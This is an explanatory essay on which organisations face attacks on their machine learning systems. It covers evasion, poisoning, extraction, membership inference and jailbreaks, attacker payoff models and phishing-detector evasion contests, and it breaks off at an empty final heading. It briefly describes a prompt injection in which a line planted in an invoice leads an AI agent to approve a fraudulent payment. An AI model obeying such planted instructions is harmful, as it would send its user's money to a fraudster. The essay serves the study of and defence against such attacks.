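# Which organisations face attacks on their machine learning systems, and how attackers' incentives determine the likelihood

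## What counts as an attack on machine learning, and what makes an organisation a target

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This training produces a model, which takes an input and returns an output, such as a paragraph of text or the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack such models and how to defend them. Its early work, in 2004, dealt with spam filters. The field grew quickly about ten years later, after researchers found an efficient way to make image-recognition models misread pictures that look normal to people.

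A bank might run a fraud-detection model, which scores each payment and holds back the suspicious ones, and an ordinary payroll system, which pays the staff from a table of salaries. Criminals have reasons to attack both. They can steal an administrator's password, encrypt the records and demand a ransom, or bribe an employee. These attacks work as well against the servers that host the fraud model as against payroll, and they don't concern machine learning. The fraud model is also open to an attack that does, and that payroll doesn't face. A thief may get money out of the bank without breaking into anything, by making a theft resemble the purchases that the model has learned to treat as normal.

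The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a similar distinction. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". The institute leaves attacks on the platforms that models run on to ordinary cybersecurity, but notes that many AI systems are open to both.

### The main attacks and who gains from them

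Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. For example, a thief with a stolen card number might split one large purchase into several that resemble the cardholder's usual ones, so that the bank's model passes each of them. Formally, if a model M labels an input x correctly, then x + ε is an adversarial example when the change ε leaves the true label the same but causes M to label the input wrongly. Researchers often require ε to be too small for a person to notice. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, point out that this requirement makes little sense where no person inspects the input, as with malware, which an attacker can change a great deal as long as it still works.

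Poisoning happens earlier, in the data a model learns from. Suppose the bank retrains its model every month on recent payments. A gang could run small, harmless payments through a shop it controls until the model treats that shop as safe, then put stolen cards through it. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning when the attacker supplies the examples but someone else labels them. The gang wants errors on inputs it chooses. Other attackers plant a backdoor, a pattern that produces the wrong answer whenever it appears in an input. Some simply make the model less accurate overall, which would be more useful for extortion than for theft.

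Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it. A competitor of the firm that sells the bank its fraud software could submit thousands of invented payments, record the scores and train its own model on them, saving much of the development cost. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it is a form of extraction when the owner of the copied model has not agreed. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that exact extraction is impossible, and another that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general. However, a competitor may be content with a model that does the task about as well. They also observe that extraction is often a step towards another attack. For example, a thief with a decent copy can rehearse evasion on it without alerting the bank.

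A model can also leak its training data. In membership inference, the attacker infers whether a particular record was in that data. Training reduces a model's error on the examples used, so an unusually low error on a record suggests that it was one of them. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, a blackmailer who finds that a politician's record was in the training data learns that the politician was diagnosed with the disease. Related attacks reconstruct the records or estimate a property of the whole dataset, such as the share of people from one demographic group.

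In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model serves the attacker instead of its user. This works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. If the bank gave its staff an AI agent, a language model that can act through tools such as email or payments, a fraudster could add a line to an invoice telling the agent to approve it. The fraudster would receive the money, and the employee who had asked for a summary would be blamed. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. They distinguish it from direct prompting attacks, in which the user types the hostile text, often to get round restrictions on what the model will produce (a jailbreak). The user benefits from a jailbreak at the expense of the developer or whoever the output harms.

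### Telling them apart from ordinary attacks

An attack is specific to machine learning if it would fail once the model was replaced with fixed rules or a person. Ransomware on the fraud model's servers would still work, so it is not specific to machine learning. The gang's months of harmless payments would achieve nothing against a fixed rule, because the rule does not change with the data.

The test does not always give a clear answer, because people also evade fixed rules, for instance by keeping transfers just under a reporting threshold, and a good liar can deceive a clerk. Whether the attacker could beat the replacement therefore matters less than whether they would have to do something different to beat it. Three borderline cases show how this works.

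Stealing credentials for an AI service is an ordinary attack, because it would work just as well if the service were a team of human translators. If the thief then uses the account to copy the model from its answers, that copying is model extraction, which is an attack on machine learning.

Malicious software hidden in a model file is harder to classify. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when someone loads the file. If that code steals passwords, it is an ordinary software attack, because it would work just as well inside a spreadsheet. Vassilev and colleagues are not quite consistent on this point. They limit the field to attacks that exploit the statistical properties of models, yet they also list malicious code from a supplier under model poisoning. Their example, though, is code that tampers with the randomness in training so that the finished model makes errors on chosen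 classes, and that attack does depend on how the model learns. A backdoor in the model's parameters also depends on how the model learns, and it can persist even after the buyer trains the model further.

A deepfake, a synthetic recording that passes for a real person, is an ordinary attack when it deceives a human. If a fake video of the chief executive persuades a payroll clerk to send money, there is no model on the victim's side to replace. Vassilev and colleagues count deepfakes as evasion when fraudsters use them against a face-recognition system, but the replacement test is somewhat stricter. If the same video would also have fooled a human checking identities, the attack did not depend on a weakness in the model.

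The deepfake case also shows why attacks on AI should be distinguished from attacks that use it. *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2023) divides "offensive AI" into the use of AI, for example to impersonate an employer's voice or find flaws in software, and the abuse of AI, meaning adversarial machine learning. An organisation that owns no model can still be attacked with AI, but it is exposed to evasion and poisoning only through a supplier's model. Some campaigns combine the two, as when malware uses its own model to evade an intrusion detector that is also a model.

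### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes who might attack a system and how. In this field, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, it usually covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The card thief's goal is to have purchases on stolen cards approved. The thief knows that the bank scores payments and can guess that amount, place and time matter, but has seen neither the algorithm nor the training data. The thief's capabilities are limited to making payments with the stolen cards and seeing which go through. The strategy is to try a small purchase first and then imitate the cardholder's habits. A dishonest data scientist at the bank might have the same goal but different knowledge, capabilities and strategy.

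Knowledge has levels, and the literature usually names them by the colour of a box:

- With full knowledge ("white-box"), the attacker knows the training data, the design of the model and its parameters. Mirsky and colleagues think this unlikely in practice but useful to study, since it puts an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve.
- With partial knowledge ("gray-box"), the attacker knows some of this, perhaps the learning algorithm but not the data.
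- With minimal knowledge ("black-box"), the attacker knows roughly what the model is for and what sort of information it uses. Such an attacker may still be able to send queries and read the answers.

An attacker who lacks full knowledge of the target model can train a substitute and develop the attack against it, because attacks often transfer from one model to another.

Authors use the colour terms loosely. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper with a "white-box" attacker and another with a "gray-box" attacker who both knew everything except the training data. They recommend dropping the colours and stating what the attacker knows about each component of the system. This advice addresses the larger problem that most threat models in research describe only the model. A deployed system also includes software that prepares the input, rules that catch known cases before any model runs, and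 staff who review the doubtful ones. An attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about how its inputs are prepared therefore has only limited knowledge of the system. A thief might poison a dataset or bribe a reviewer, but in either case the aim is to get past the detection system.

How much an outsider can learn about a machine learning system depends on how the organisation exposes it, and Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish three types. An open system has public source code, as with OpenPilot, a driving-assistance program, or GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Users of a closed system cannot inspect its code or components, but they can send it inputs and see the outputs, either freely (as with Google Translate) or for a fee or with a query limit. An invisible system runs behind another service, and the people whose behaviour it evaluates may not know whether,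 when or why it acted.

The bank's fraud model is invisible to its customers. A payment might be declined because of the fraud score, the credit limit or a fault at the shop, and a suspicious account might draw no response for weeks. Many attacks in the research literature rely on trial and error, which needs the prompt, clear feedback that these customers lack. The same model is open to the engineers who wrote it, so the category depends on the person as well as the system. An invisible model is not necessarily robust, since a crude trick may work on the first attempt.

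### Vulnerability, likelihood and harm

A threat model sets out what an attacker could do, but discussions of AI security often confuse this with whether anyone will do it. A system is vulnerable to an attack if the attack would succeed when tried under stated conditions. Attack likelihood is the chance that someone attempts the attack in a stated period. Harm is what the organisation, or anyone else, loses if the attack succeeds.

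Suppose a research team with full access to the bank's model gets nine in ten altered payments past it. This shows that the model is vulnerable to an attacker with full access, but not that any thief has such access, that a thief would take the trouble while cruder methods still work, or how much the bank would lose before it noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues propose that the defender first estimate likelihood from the attacker's benefit and cost, then combine likelihood with damage to get risk, and only then ask whether a countermeasure is worth its price. Researchers have often skipped the first step. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% did not mention economics.

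Organisations differ most in how likely they are to be attacked. A company that forecasts demand in its staff canteen may use the same kind of model as the bank, with the same technical weaknesses, but hardly anyone would profit from misleading it, whereas thieves who mislead the bank's model can get money. An organisation becomes a target when its model controls or contains something an outsider wants (a payment, a ranking, private records, the model itself), the outsider has some way to reach it, and the expected payoff is better than the alternatives. The harm done is not proportional to the attacker's gain. A fraudster who takes £2,000 may cost the bank several times that in refunds and staff time, while a competitor who copies a model may profit greatly without disrupting the owner's service.

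Different kinds of evidence bear on these quantities. Researchers can use theory to work out when an attack should be worthwhile, given assumptions about gains and costs. Experiments can show whether an attack works and how much effort it takes. Records from deployed systems can show what people tried against a particular target, but only if its operator noticed. Surveys show which attacks organisations fear and prepare for, which may differ from those they face. A reported case, if accurate, proves that somebody thought an attack was worth attempting, but a collection of such cases cannot show how often attacks happen, because many victims never find out and others keep quiet.

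## How an attacker's expected payoff determines whether an attack is made

Economists and security researchers usually start from a simple model of the attacker, in which someone considering an attack weighs the likely gain against the cost and the risk of punishment. The expected payoff is

payoff = s·G − C − d·L

where s is the chance of success, G the gain from a success, C the cost of the attack, d the chance of being punished and L the loss from the punishment. A thief who has a 10% chance of stealing $1,000, spends $30 on the attempt and runs a 1% risk of a $5,000 fine can expect to make $100 − $30 − $50 = $20.

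An attack makes sense only if its payoff is positive and exceeds the payoff of everything else the attacker could do with the same time and money, including other attacks on the same victim, attacks on other victims, and honest work. The thief in the example wouldn't carry out the attack if a cruder theft brought in $40.

Both conditions come from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of using the same resources elsewhere. Utility is how much the person values an outcome, which need not be proportional to money. If p is the chance of conviction, Y the income from the offence and f the punishment expressed in money, the expected utility is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y). Becker also let the number of offences of one kind depend on the penalties for competing offences, so a crackdown on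 one crime may push people into another.

The simple formula leaves out U and takes money at face value, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 the same as a 10% chance of losing $10,000. That is right only for someone indifferent to risk. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on the number of offences than the size of the punishment did. In this theory, this means offenders on balance like risk. If computer criminals resemble them, a rare but severe penalty deters less than d·L implies.

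### Attack trees

In 2006 Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, applied this reasoning to computer security. An attack tree breaks the attacker's goal into steps. At some points the attacker must complete every step below, and at others any one of them will do. The analyst estimates the cost, chance of success and expected penalties of each basic step, then works up the tree, choosing the most profitable branch wherever the attacker has a choice. Their payoff formula separates the expected penalty after a success (π₁) from the expected penalty after a failure (π₀):

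payoff = s·(G − π₁) − C − (1 − s)·π₀

If the two penalties are equal, this reduces to the formula above. In one of their illustrations, an attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of gaining $150,000. With penalties included, the attacker expects to lose $100. At an 11% chance of success, the expected profit would be about $1,400, so an analyst who misjudges s by one percentage point can be wrong about whether the attack is profitable.

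Buldas and colleagues' main example is a software company whose competitor might steal unreleased code and reach the market first, which would be worth $6 million to the competitor. They based the example on a real analysis but changed all the figures. If only the theft is counted, bribing a programmer loses the competitor $561,000 on average, hiring a hacker earns about $4,000, and hiring a burglar earns about $2.5 million, so the company's main weakness is its physical security. Once the competitor also pays $1 million to turn the code into a product and risks a lawsuit, the whole plan earns $319,000. Doubling the burglar's expected penalties would only reduce that to $219,000. Halving the burglar's chance of getting in would turn it into a loss of $896,000, so Buldas and colleagues recommend this measure even though it costs twice as much as the other.

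However, this recommendation assumes that the competitor pays for every step, including $1 million for product development, even if the burglary fails. A real competitor could wait to see whether the burglar got the code before developing the product. On the same figures, a competitor who waits would still expect to make about $577,000 with the improved locks. In general, costs that an attacker can postpone until the early steps have worked deter less than costs that come first. In attacks on machine learning systems, the cost of learning how a model behaves usually comes first.

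### A worked example: the fraud model and the telephone

Suppose a gang has bought the details of a bank's customers and gains $500 from each successful theft. For simplicity, assume there is no penalty. The gang could study the bank's fraud model and disguise its payments to get past it, which is called evasion. It could also attempt thefts without any disguise, or telephone the customers and persuade them to send money.

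| Method | One-off cost | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Net gain per attempt | Payoff from 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the model, then evade it | $50,000 | $5 | 20% | $95 | $45,000 |
| Plain attempts | none | $5 | 5% | $20 | $20,000 |
| Deceive customers by telephone | none | $20 | 15% | $55 | $55,000 |

At $95 per attempt, the gang recovers the $50,000 cost of studying the model after about 527 attempts. But studying the model earns only $75 more per attempt than making plain attempts, so it is worth the cost only after about 667 attempts. Compared with using the telephone, the advantage is only $40 per attempt, and the gang needs more than 1,250 attempts.

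A researcher who tested the evasion attack against plain attempts would correctly find that it quadruples the success rate, but a gang with 1,000 customer records would still do better to use the telephone. Although the model's weakness is the same in every case, whether anyone attacks it depends on how many times they can use what they learn and how good their other options are.

The gang has to make enough attempts before its knowledge goes out of date. If the bank changes its model so that the gang has to repeat the study halfway through, the number of attempts needed to match the profit from using the telephone doubles to 2,500. If a specialist does the study once and ten gangs share the cost, each pays $5,000 and needs only 125 attempts. A market in attack tools can therefore make an attack worthwhile for people who would never have developed it themselves.

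Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that the expensive part of a criminal's work is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable mark in common, rather than computing an adversarial example. Experiments that measure attack costs may therefore miss most of the one-off cost.

The telephone is an alternative to evasion only if both methods need the same scarce resource. In the example, both use up customer records. If the gang had plenty of records and a separate team of callers, it could do both. The study would then only have to yield more than the plain attempts, and the threshold would fall back to 667.

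Suppose every attempt, whatever the method, carries a one in 1,000 chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $50,000. This lowers the expected net gain from each attempt by $50. Plain attempts now lose money and the telephone earns only $5 per attempt, but it still takes 1,250 attempts for the study to earn more than the telephone, because the penalty reduces both payoffs equally. Harsher punishment for fraud in general may persuade people to give up fraud, but only something that makes attacking the model worse than the other methods will steer them away from the model in particular.

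### Attacking everyone or attacking someone

The way an attack's cost grows with the number of victims also helps explain why most computer users escape attack even though many take few precautions. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) distinguishes scalable attacks such as spam, in which doubling the number of victims less than doubles the cost, from non-scalable attacks, in which each victim takes additional work. An attacker who spends an afternoon researching the recipient of a fraudulent email is making a non-scalable attack.

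For the same money, a targeted attacker reaches far fewer people than a spammer. Herley uses a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If the campaign just broke even, a targeted attacker with the same budget could spend an hour on each of 386 people at the US minimum wage. The reward from an attack is N·Y·V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y the fraction who succumb and V the average value extracted from each. Because the spammer's N is roughly 900,000 times larger, the targeted attacker's Y·V must be larger by the same factor to match the spammer's reward.

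A higher success rate alone doesn't justify the expense of a targeted attack. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a personalised one. At the spammer's prices, this 4.5-fold increase would justify spending only an extra two or three thousandths of a cent per email. A targeted attacker therefore needs victims worth far more than the average, and must be able to identify them. Such victims exist because wealth is concentrated, but since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average wealth, a targeted attacker should ignore nearly everyone.

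*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) models an attacker who targets many users and can find out which ones are careless only by attacking them. The expected gain from each user is the chance that they succumb times their value to the attacker, reduced by the chance that a bank or other provider catches the fraud. The attacker's total expected gain is the sum of these amounts minus the cost of the whole campaign. Some people use their dog's name as a bank password, which is a serious weakness for each of them. But finding out the names of a million dogs costs more than the few accounts it would open are worth, so careless users are protected because most others are not careless in the same way.

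According to Florêncio and Herley, an attacker who wants one particular victim looks for the method with the best ratio of success to cost against that victim, so the victim's weakest point matters and other people's precautions offer no protection. Their analysis covers consumers and excludes attackers who know their victims or value them for reasons other than money. Attackers often have such non-financial reasons for targeting an organisation with a valuable model.

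Studying a bank's fraud model takes effort specific to that bank, as in a targeted attack. But the model may screen millions of payments, so attackers can reuse what they learn many times with little extra effort. If many banks buy the same model from one supplier, the same attack may even work across banks. Attackers can also reuse what they learn about a content filter or a ranking system. A model used only a few times a year, for instance to value a company for a takeover, gives them little chance to do this, so somebody would attack it only if one success were worth a great deal.

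Targeted attackers also have to find profitable victims. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* treats this as a classification problem. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, they must find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times more common in women with breast cancer than in women without it. An organisation that advertises its use of AI in fraud detection or hiring makes this search easier, though the advertisement doesn't reveal whether its model is easy to fool.

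According to the same article, turning access into money is much harder than it looks, so G is easy to overestimate. A thief who steals a bank password still has to get the money out, and banks can reverse most transfers. The thief needs an intermediary who will accept a reversible transfer and send on an irreversible one, and such intermediaries are scarce. Similarly, the payoff from attacking a machine learning system depends on what the attacker can do with a wrong prediction. A misclassified photograph of a panda is worth nothing to anyone, while a misclassified payment is worth whatever the thief can withdraw before the bank reverses it.

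### The work-averse attacker

The work needed to develop an attack should also affect when attackers replace it. Writing a new exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) takes a lot of work up front, while reusing an old one takes little. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2022) argues that an attacker who minimises work will therefore keep the old exploit until so many targets have fixed the flaw that a new one is worth developing. The model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and his colleagues found this pattern in a large collection of recorded attacks.

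The gang in the worked example faces the same choice if a change to the bank's model cuts its success rate from 20% to 15%. It still earns $70 per attempt with its old disguise. A new study would restore the $95 but cost $50,000, and at an extra $25 per attempt the gang would need 2,000 more attempts to recover that. So the gang carries on with a method that the bank has partly defeated. A bank that sees only old methods therefore can't conclude that nobody is able to invent new ones.

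The evidence in that work concerns flaws in ordinary software, which can be patched. A model's susceptibility to evasion usually cannot be, so a disguise may keep working for years, which would make attackers even slower to innovate. But a model that is retrained automatically every week could quickly make a disguise ineffective, with little effort from the defender. Which effect is larger probably varies by system.

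### Attacker costs in machine learning theory

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early treatment of the attacker's costs in machine learning theory, models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a cost for each change to a message. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if the benefit exceeds their cost.

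Suppose a thief wants to make a $500 purchase with a stolen card, and the bank's fraud model looks at the purchase's time, size and location. Changing the time costs nothing, splitting the purchase into smaller ones costs $40 in fees, and buying from a shop near the cardholder's home costs $300 in travel and help. The thief keeps $460 if changing the time and size is enough to evade the model, and $160 if the location must change too. The bank can deter the thief by making evasion cost more than $500, even if evasion remains possible. If the thief could instead earn $55 from a telephone call using the same customer record, a cost above $445 would be enough.

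In the game the classifier then takes the disguises into account. When it sees a payment x′ that looks innocent, it asks which fraudulent payments a thief would have altered to look like x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | fraud) = Σ P(x | fraud), over every x that the thief would turn into x′

The classifier rates a payment as more suspicious if a fraudster could easily have disguised a fraudulent payment to look like it, but not if the disguise would have been difficult. In the spam experiments, this classifier did considerably better against the adversary than an ordinary one. However, some honest customers' payments will also look like disguised fraud.

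The game assumes that the adversary knows the classifier exactly, and that the classifier is built with full knowledge of what every change costs the adversary. It also assumes that the adversary responds to the original classifier, not to the version adjusted to anticipate that response. A thief who realised what the bank had done would choose a different disguise, and the bank would have to adjust again.

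*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier. Its attacker can only submit examples and see whether the classifier accepts them. The attacker has an ideal input, such as the most persuasive version of a spam message, and an input loses value to the attacker as it departs from that ideal. Under certain assumptions about this loss of value, an attacker facing a linear classifier, which adds up a weighted score for each feature, can find an accepted input with close to the smallest possible loss in a practical number of queries. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close to the minimum loss as desired. If they are yes-or-no features and changing any one of them loses the same value, the attacker can keep the loss to at most twice the minimum.

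In the payoff formula, C now has two parts: the effort of finding a disguise and the loss from having to use it. A spammer who must dilute the sales pitch to get a message through bears the second part even if the queries were free. The theory counts queries but leaves out their cost. A query to a public translation service may cost a fraction of a cent, while a query to a bank's fraud model may use up a stolen card, alert the bank and never return an answer. An attack that is efficient in this theory can therefore still be a bad investment.

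### Goals other than money

The examples so far have involved money, but Becker defined the income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so the theory has always allowed for other rewards. Buldas and colleagues propose expressing fear, recognition among hackers and similar goals in money, though they admit that terrorism does not fit their model well. Any goal can be valued at the amount of money for which the attacker would give it up. However, nobody can observe this amount directly, and different goals change different terms of the formula.

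A state that wants a foreign company's model usually has the alternative of building its own, so the theft is worth the cost and delay it saves, plus whatever the state gains by knowing what its rival can do. People working for their own government have little reason to fear prosecution at home, so d·L may be close to zero for them even if it is high for an ordinary criminal. A state can also afford a large one-off cost, and it doesn't need 1,250 attempts if a single success is worth millions.

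Protesters may attack an organisation to embarrass it or to stop it from using a system they object to. They gain from the harm itself, whereas for a thief the harm is a side effect. They might therefore lower a model's accuracy even if nobody makes money from it, which a thief would have no reason to do. They also gain less from concealing an attack, because a protest fails if no one notices it.

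An attacker who wants a reputation needs to show that an attack works, often only once. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* notes that a few screenshots may be all that such an attacker wants. This attacker does not have to turn access into money, a problem that stops many financial attacks. Because the reward is reputation, the first person to break a famous system gains much more than the tenth, so these attacks probably concentrate on new and well-known models.

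Curiosity can make C negative. Someone who likes puzzles may enjoy the hours spent on a jailbreak, and may go on long after a paid criminal would have stopped. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Twitter users taught it to produce racist messages. Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite this in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* as a case of poisoning by ordinary people. No one needed to be paid, and large numbers of people could take part with almost no effort or expense.

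If an analyst can add any amount of psychic income after the fact, every attack can be called rational, and the theory can't be used to predict attacks. An estimate of non-financial gain is therefore useful only if it rests on evidence other than the attack it is supposed to explain, such as what a group has said it wants or how much it has spent on similar goals before.

### From payoffs to probabilities

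The two conditions give a yes-or-no answer, but real attackers make mistakes, have incomplete information and differ from one another. The quantal response rule, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) developed for games in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games*, replaces the yes or no with a probability. Better options are more likely, but worse ones remain possible. In its most common form, the probability that an attacker chooses option i is

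P(i) = exp(λπ_i) / Σ exp(λπ_j)

where π_i is the payoff of option i, the sum runs over all the options, and λ measures how strongly the attacker responds to differences in payoff. If λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows, the attacker becomes more and more certain to choose the best option.

In the worked example, the payoffs at 1,000 attempts are $45,000 for studying the model, $20,000 for plain attempts, $55,000 for the telephone and zero for doing nothing. With λ = 0.1 per $1,000, the exponentials are about 90.0, 7.4, 244.7 and 1. The gang therefore has about a 26% chance of studying the model, 2% of making plain attempts, 71% of using the telephone and 0.3% of doing nothing. At 2,000 attempts, the first three payoffs rise to $140,000, $40,000 and $110,000, and the chance that the gang studies the model rises to about 95%.

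These figures are less precise than they look because they depend on λ, which no one has measured for this gang. With λ = 0.02, the probabilities at 1,000 attempts become 31%, 19%, 38% and 13%. Analysts can estimate λ from enough past choices, but records of criminals choosing between attacking a fraud model and using the telephone are hard to obtain.

The results also depend on how the analyst divides up the options. Suppose the gang could also deceive customers by text message, with the same payoff as by telephone. The rule treats this as a separate option, so the probability of an attack on the model falls from 26% to 15%, even though the model and the gang's abilities are unchanged. It would be more sensible to treat calls and messages as two versions of one option. Some variants of the rule do this, but the analyst must also judge which options resemble each other.

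The 26% figure is the chance that one gang that considers this bank will choose to study its model. The likelihood that the bank faces such an attack in a given year also depends on how many gangs consider it. If three gangs considered it and decided independently, the likelihood would be about 60%. Many more than three may consider a well-known bank, and perhaps none will consider a small one.

### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

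Quantal response deals with an attacker who chooses imperfectly. A bank has the additional problem that it doesn't know the payoffs. Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) introduced in a paper called *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, addresses this by treating the attacker's values and beliefs as uncertain quantities in the defender's decision. In outline, the defender

1. lists the available defences and the attacks that might follow each one;
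2. assigns a probability distribution to each thing it doesn't know about the attacker, such as the gain, the costs and the attacker's own estimate of success;
3. draws a set of values from these distributions, works out which attack would be best for an attacker with those values, and repeats this many times;
4. takes the share of draws in which each attack comes out best as the probability of that attack, given the defence;
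5. chooses the defence with the best expected result for itself.

Suppose the bank knows the costs and success rates in the worked example but not how many customer records the gang has. It thinks any number between 500 and 2,500 is equally likely. The gang's best choice is to study the model if it has more than 1,250 records, which has a probability of 62.5%, and to attack by telephone if it has fewer. If the bank made its model harder to study, so that the one-off cost rose to $80,000, the threshold would rise to 2,000 records. The probability of an attack on the model would then fall to 25%, and the probability of a telephone attack would rise from 37.5% to 75%.

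*Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to the game of Dalvi and colleagues. Its classifier needs only a probability distribution over the adversary's cost for each disguise, rather than the exact cost, which is much closer to a real bank's position. The method leaves the defender with a regress, because the attacker's best choice may depend on what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the defender expects the attacker to do, and so on. In practice the analyst stops after a step or two and assigns a distribution to the remaining unknowns.

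### Cox's objection

Many risk assessments multiply the probability of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and the damage it would do, without modelling the attacker's payoff. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (Cox, 2008) criticises this practice. The probability of an attack, unlike that of an earthquake, depends on the defences, because attackers look for a target that is still worth attacking. They may also know something the defender doesn't that makes the defender's estimate wrong. On this view, the probability of an attack depends on what both sides know and do, so the defender can't treat it as a fixed input.

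The objection applies to recent work by Raff and colleagues, who compare an ordinary machine learning model with a hardened one by assuming that a fixed fraction of all inputs are attacks. They recognise that this fraction varies between systems, and suggest that a fraud model which deals with customers is a likelier target than a model used only inside a company. But each comparison uses the same fraction for the ordinary and hardened models. If hardening worked, attackers would presumably turn to something else, and the hardened model would face fewer attacks than the calculation assumes. The company could then benefit more than the calculation suggests if the attackers left it alone, or less if they moved to another of its weak points.

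Adversarial risk analysis answers this part of the objection because it calculates a separate probability of attack for each defence. In the example above, the probability of an attack on the model was 62.5% with one defence and 25% with another. The calculation also shows where attackers go instead. A bank that looked only at its fraud model would count the drop as a success, but a bank that refunds customers tricked by telephone would want to know how much of its loss had moved to those refunds.

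The answer is less convincing on what the defender doesn't know. The probabilities come from the bank's own judgement of the gang, which more computation can't improve. If a specialist had begun selling a ready-made study for $5,000, the gang would need only 125 attempts to prefer it to the telephone, and an attack on the model would be certain across the bank's entire range. The bank would still put the probability at 62.5% because it had never heard of the seller. The method is even worse at handling attacks that the bank hasn't thought of, since any option missing from the list gets a probability of zero.

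Adversarial risk analysis is useful for comparing defences, but it is easily overrated as a forecast. A bank can check whether its ranking of two defences holds under a wide range of assumptions about the gang's records, costs and alternatives. In the example, raising the cost of studying the model changes the choice only of a gang with between 1,250 and 2,000 records. At either cost, a gang with fewer records would use the telephone and a gang with more would study the model. The higher cost never makes an attack on the model more attractive, so the bank can be fairly confident of the direction of the effect without having much confidence in either percentage.

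## What attacks cost in controlled experiments

Researchers can measure two terms in the payoff formula, the cost of an attack and its chance of success, by carrying out the attack themselves. But both depend on the attacker's skill, access and patience, so the results of one experiment don't apply to all attackers. A 2021 contest shows how much the cost can vary between people who achieve the same result.

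### The 2021 phishing contest

The organisers, security practitioners from several technology companies, gave contestants ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to collect passwords. Contestants had to alter each page so that it looked the same in a browser but got past seven machine learning detectors. Each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing, and the page evaded it if this was below 0.1. The organisers ranked contestants by their number of successful evasions, out of a possible 70, and by how few queries they sent to the detectors. The contest lasted 42 days, and a public leaderboard showed everyone's evasions and query counts.

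Four teams achieved all 70 evasions. The organisers gave their records to Apruzzese and colleagues, who reconstructed what each team did:

| Place | People | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | two | 320 | day 31 | day 42 |
| 2nd | not reported | 343 | day 31 | day 41 |
| 3rd | one | 608 | day 5 | day 12 |
| 4th | not reported | 9,982 | day 17 | by day 42 |

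Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries. The winners made the fewest, 47% fewer than the third-placed entrant. But the winners were two people who finished on the last day, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners therefore took 84 person-days, seven times the third-placed entrant's 12 (Apruzzese and colleagues say eight times). These figures count calendar days, and nobody recorded hours of work. If the winners did nothing before their first submission, they took only 22 person-days.

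If a day's work costs $200, the winners spent $14,400 more on labour than the third-placed entrant, on the higher estimate, and saved 288 queries. That saves money only if a query costs more than $50, or more than about $7 on the lower estimate.

The fourth-placed team probably automated its queries, so its attack required little human effort and may have been the cheapest of the four if queries were free. If each query used up a $5 stolen card, as it might against a bank's fraud model, the team's 9,982 queries would cost almost $50,000, and the third-placed entrant's 608 would cost about $3,000. Estimating the cost of an attack therefore requires the price of a query and the cost of labour as well as the query count.

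The rules also influenced the results. Contestants limited their queries because the number of queries affected the ranking, and from day 12 everyone could see that 608 was the number to beat. Apruzzese and colleagues think contestants would probably not have achieved the two lower counts otherwise. A criminal has no reason to limit queries unless they cost money or attract attention. Contestants also received a precise score after every query, so they could tell that a change had helped even when the page still failed. Real attackers often don't get this feedback.

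In a similar contest in 2020, one group of contestants built malware detectors and another tried to evade them. The winning detector included a layer to defend against attackers who adapt their malware through repeated queries. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted and let 23% through. Yet the winning attackers used a simple and familiar technique to get all 50 of their samples past every detector, including that one. The 23% success rate is more useful to an organisation that expects many unskilled attackers, unless one skilled attacker could sell a tool to the rest, in which case the organisation should plan for 100%.

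### Attacking a model without its data

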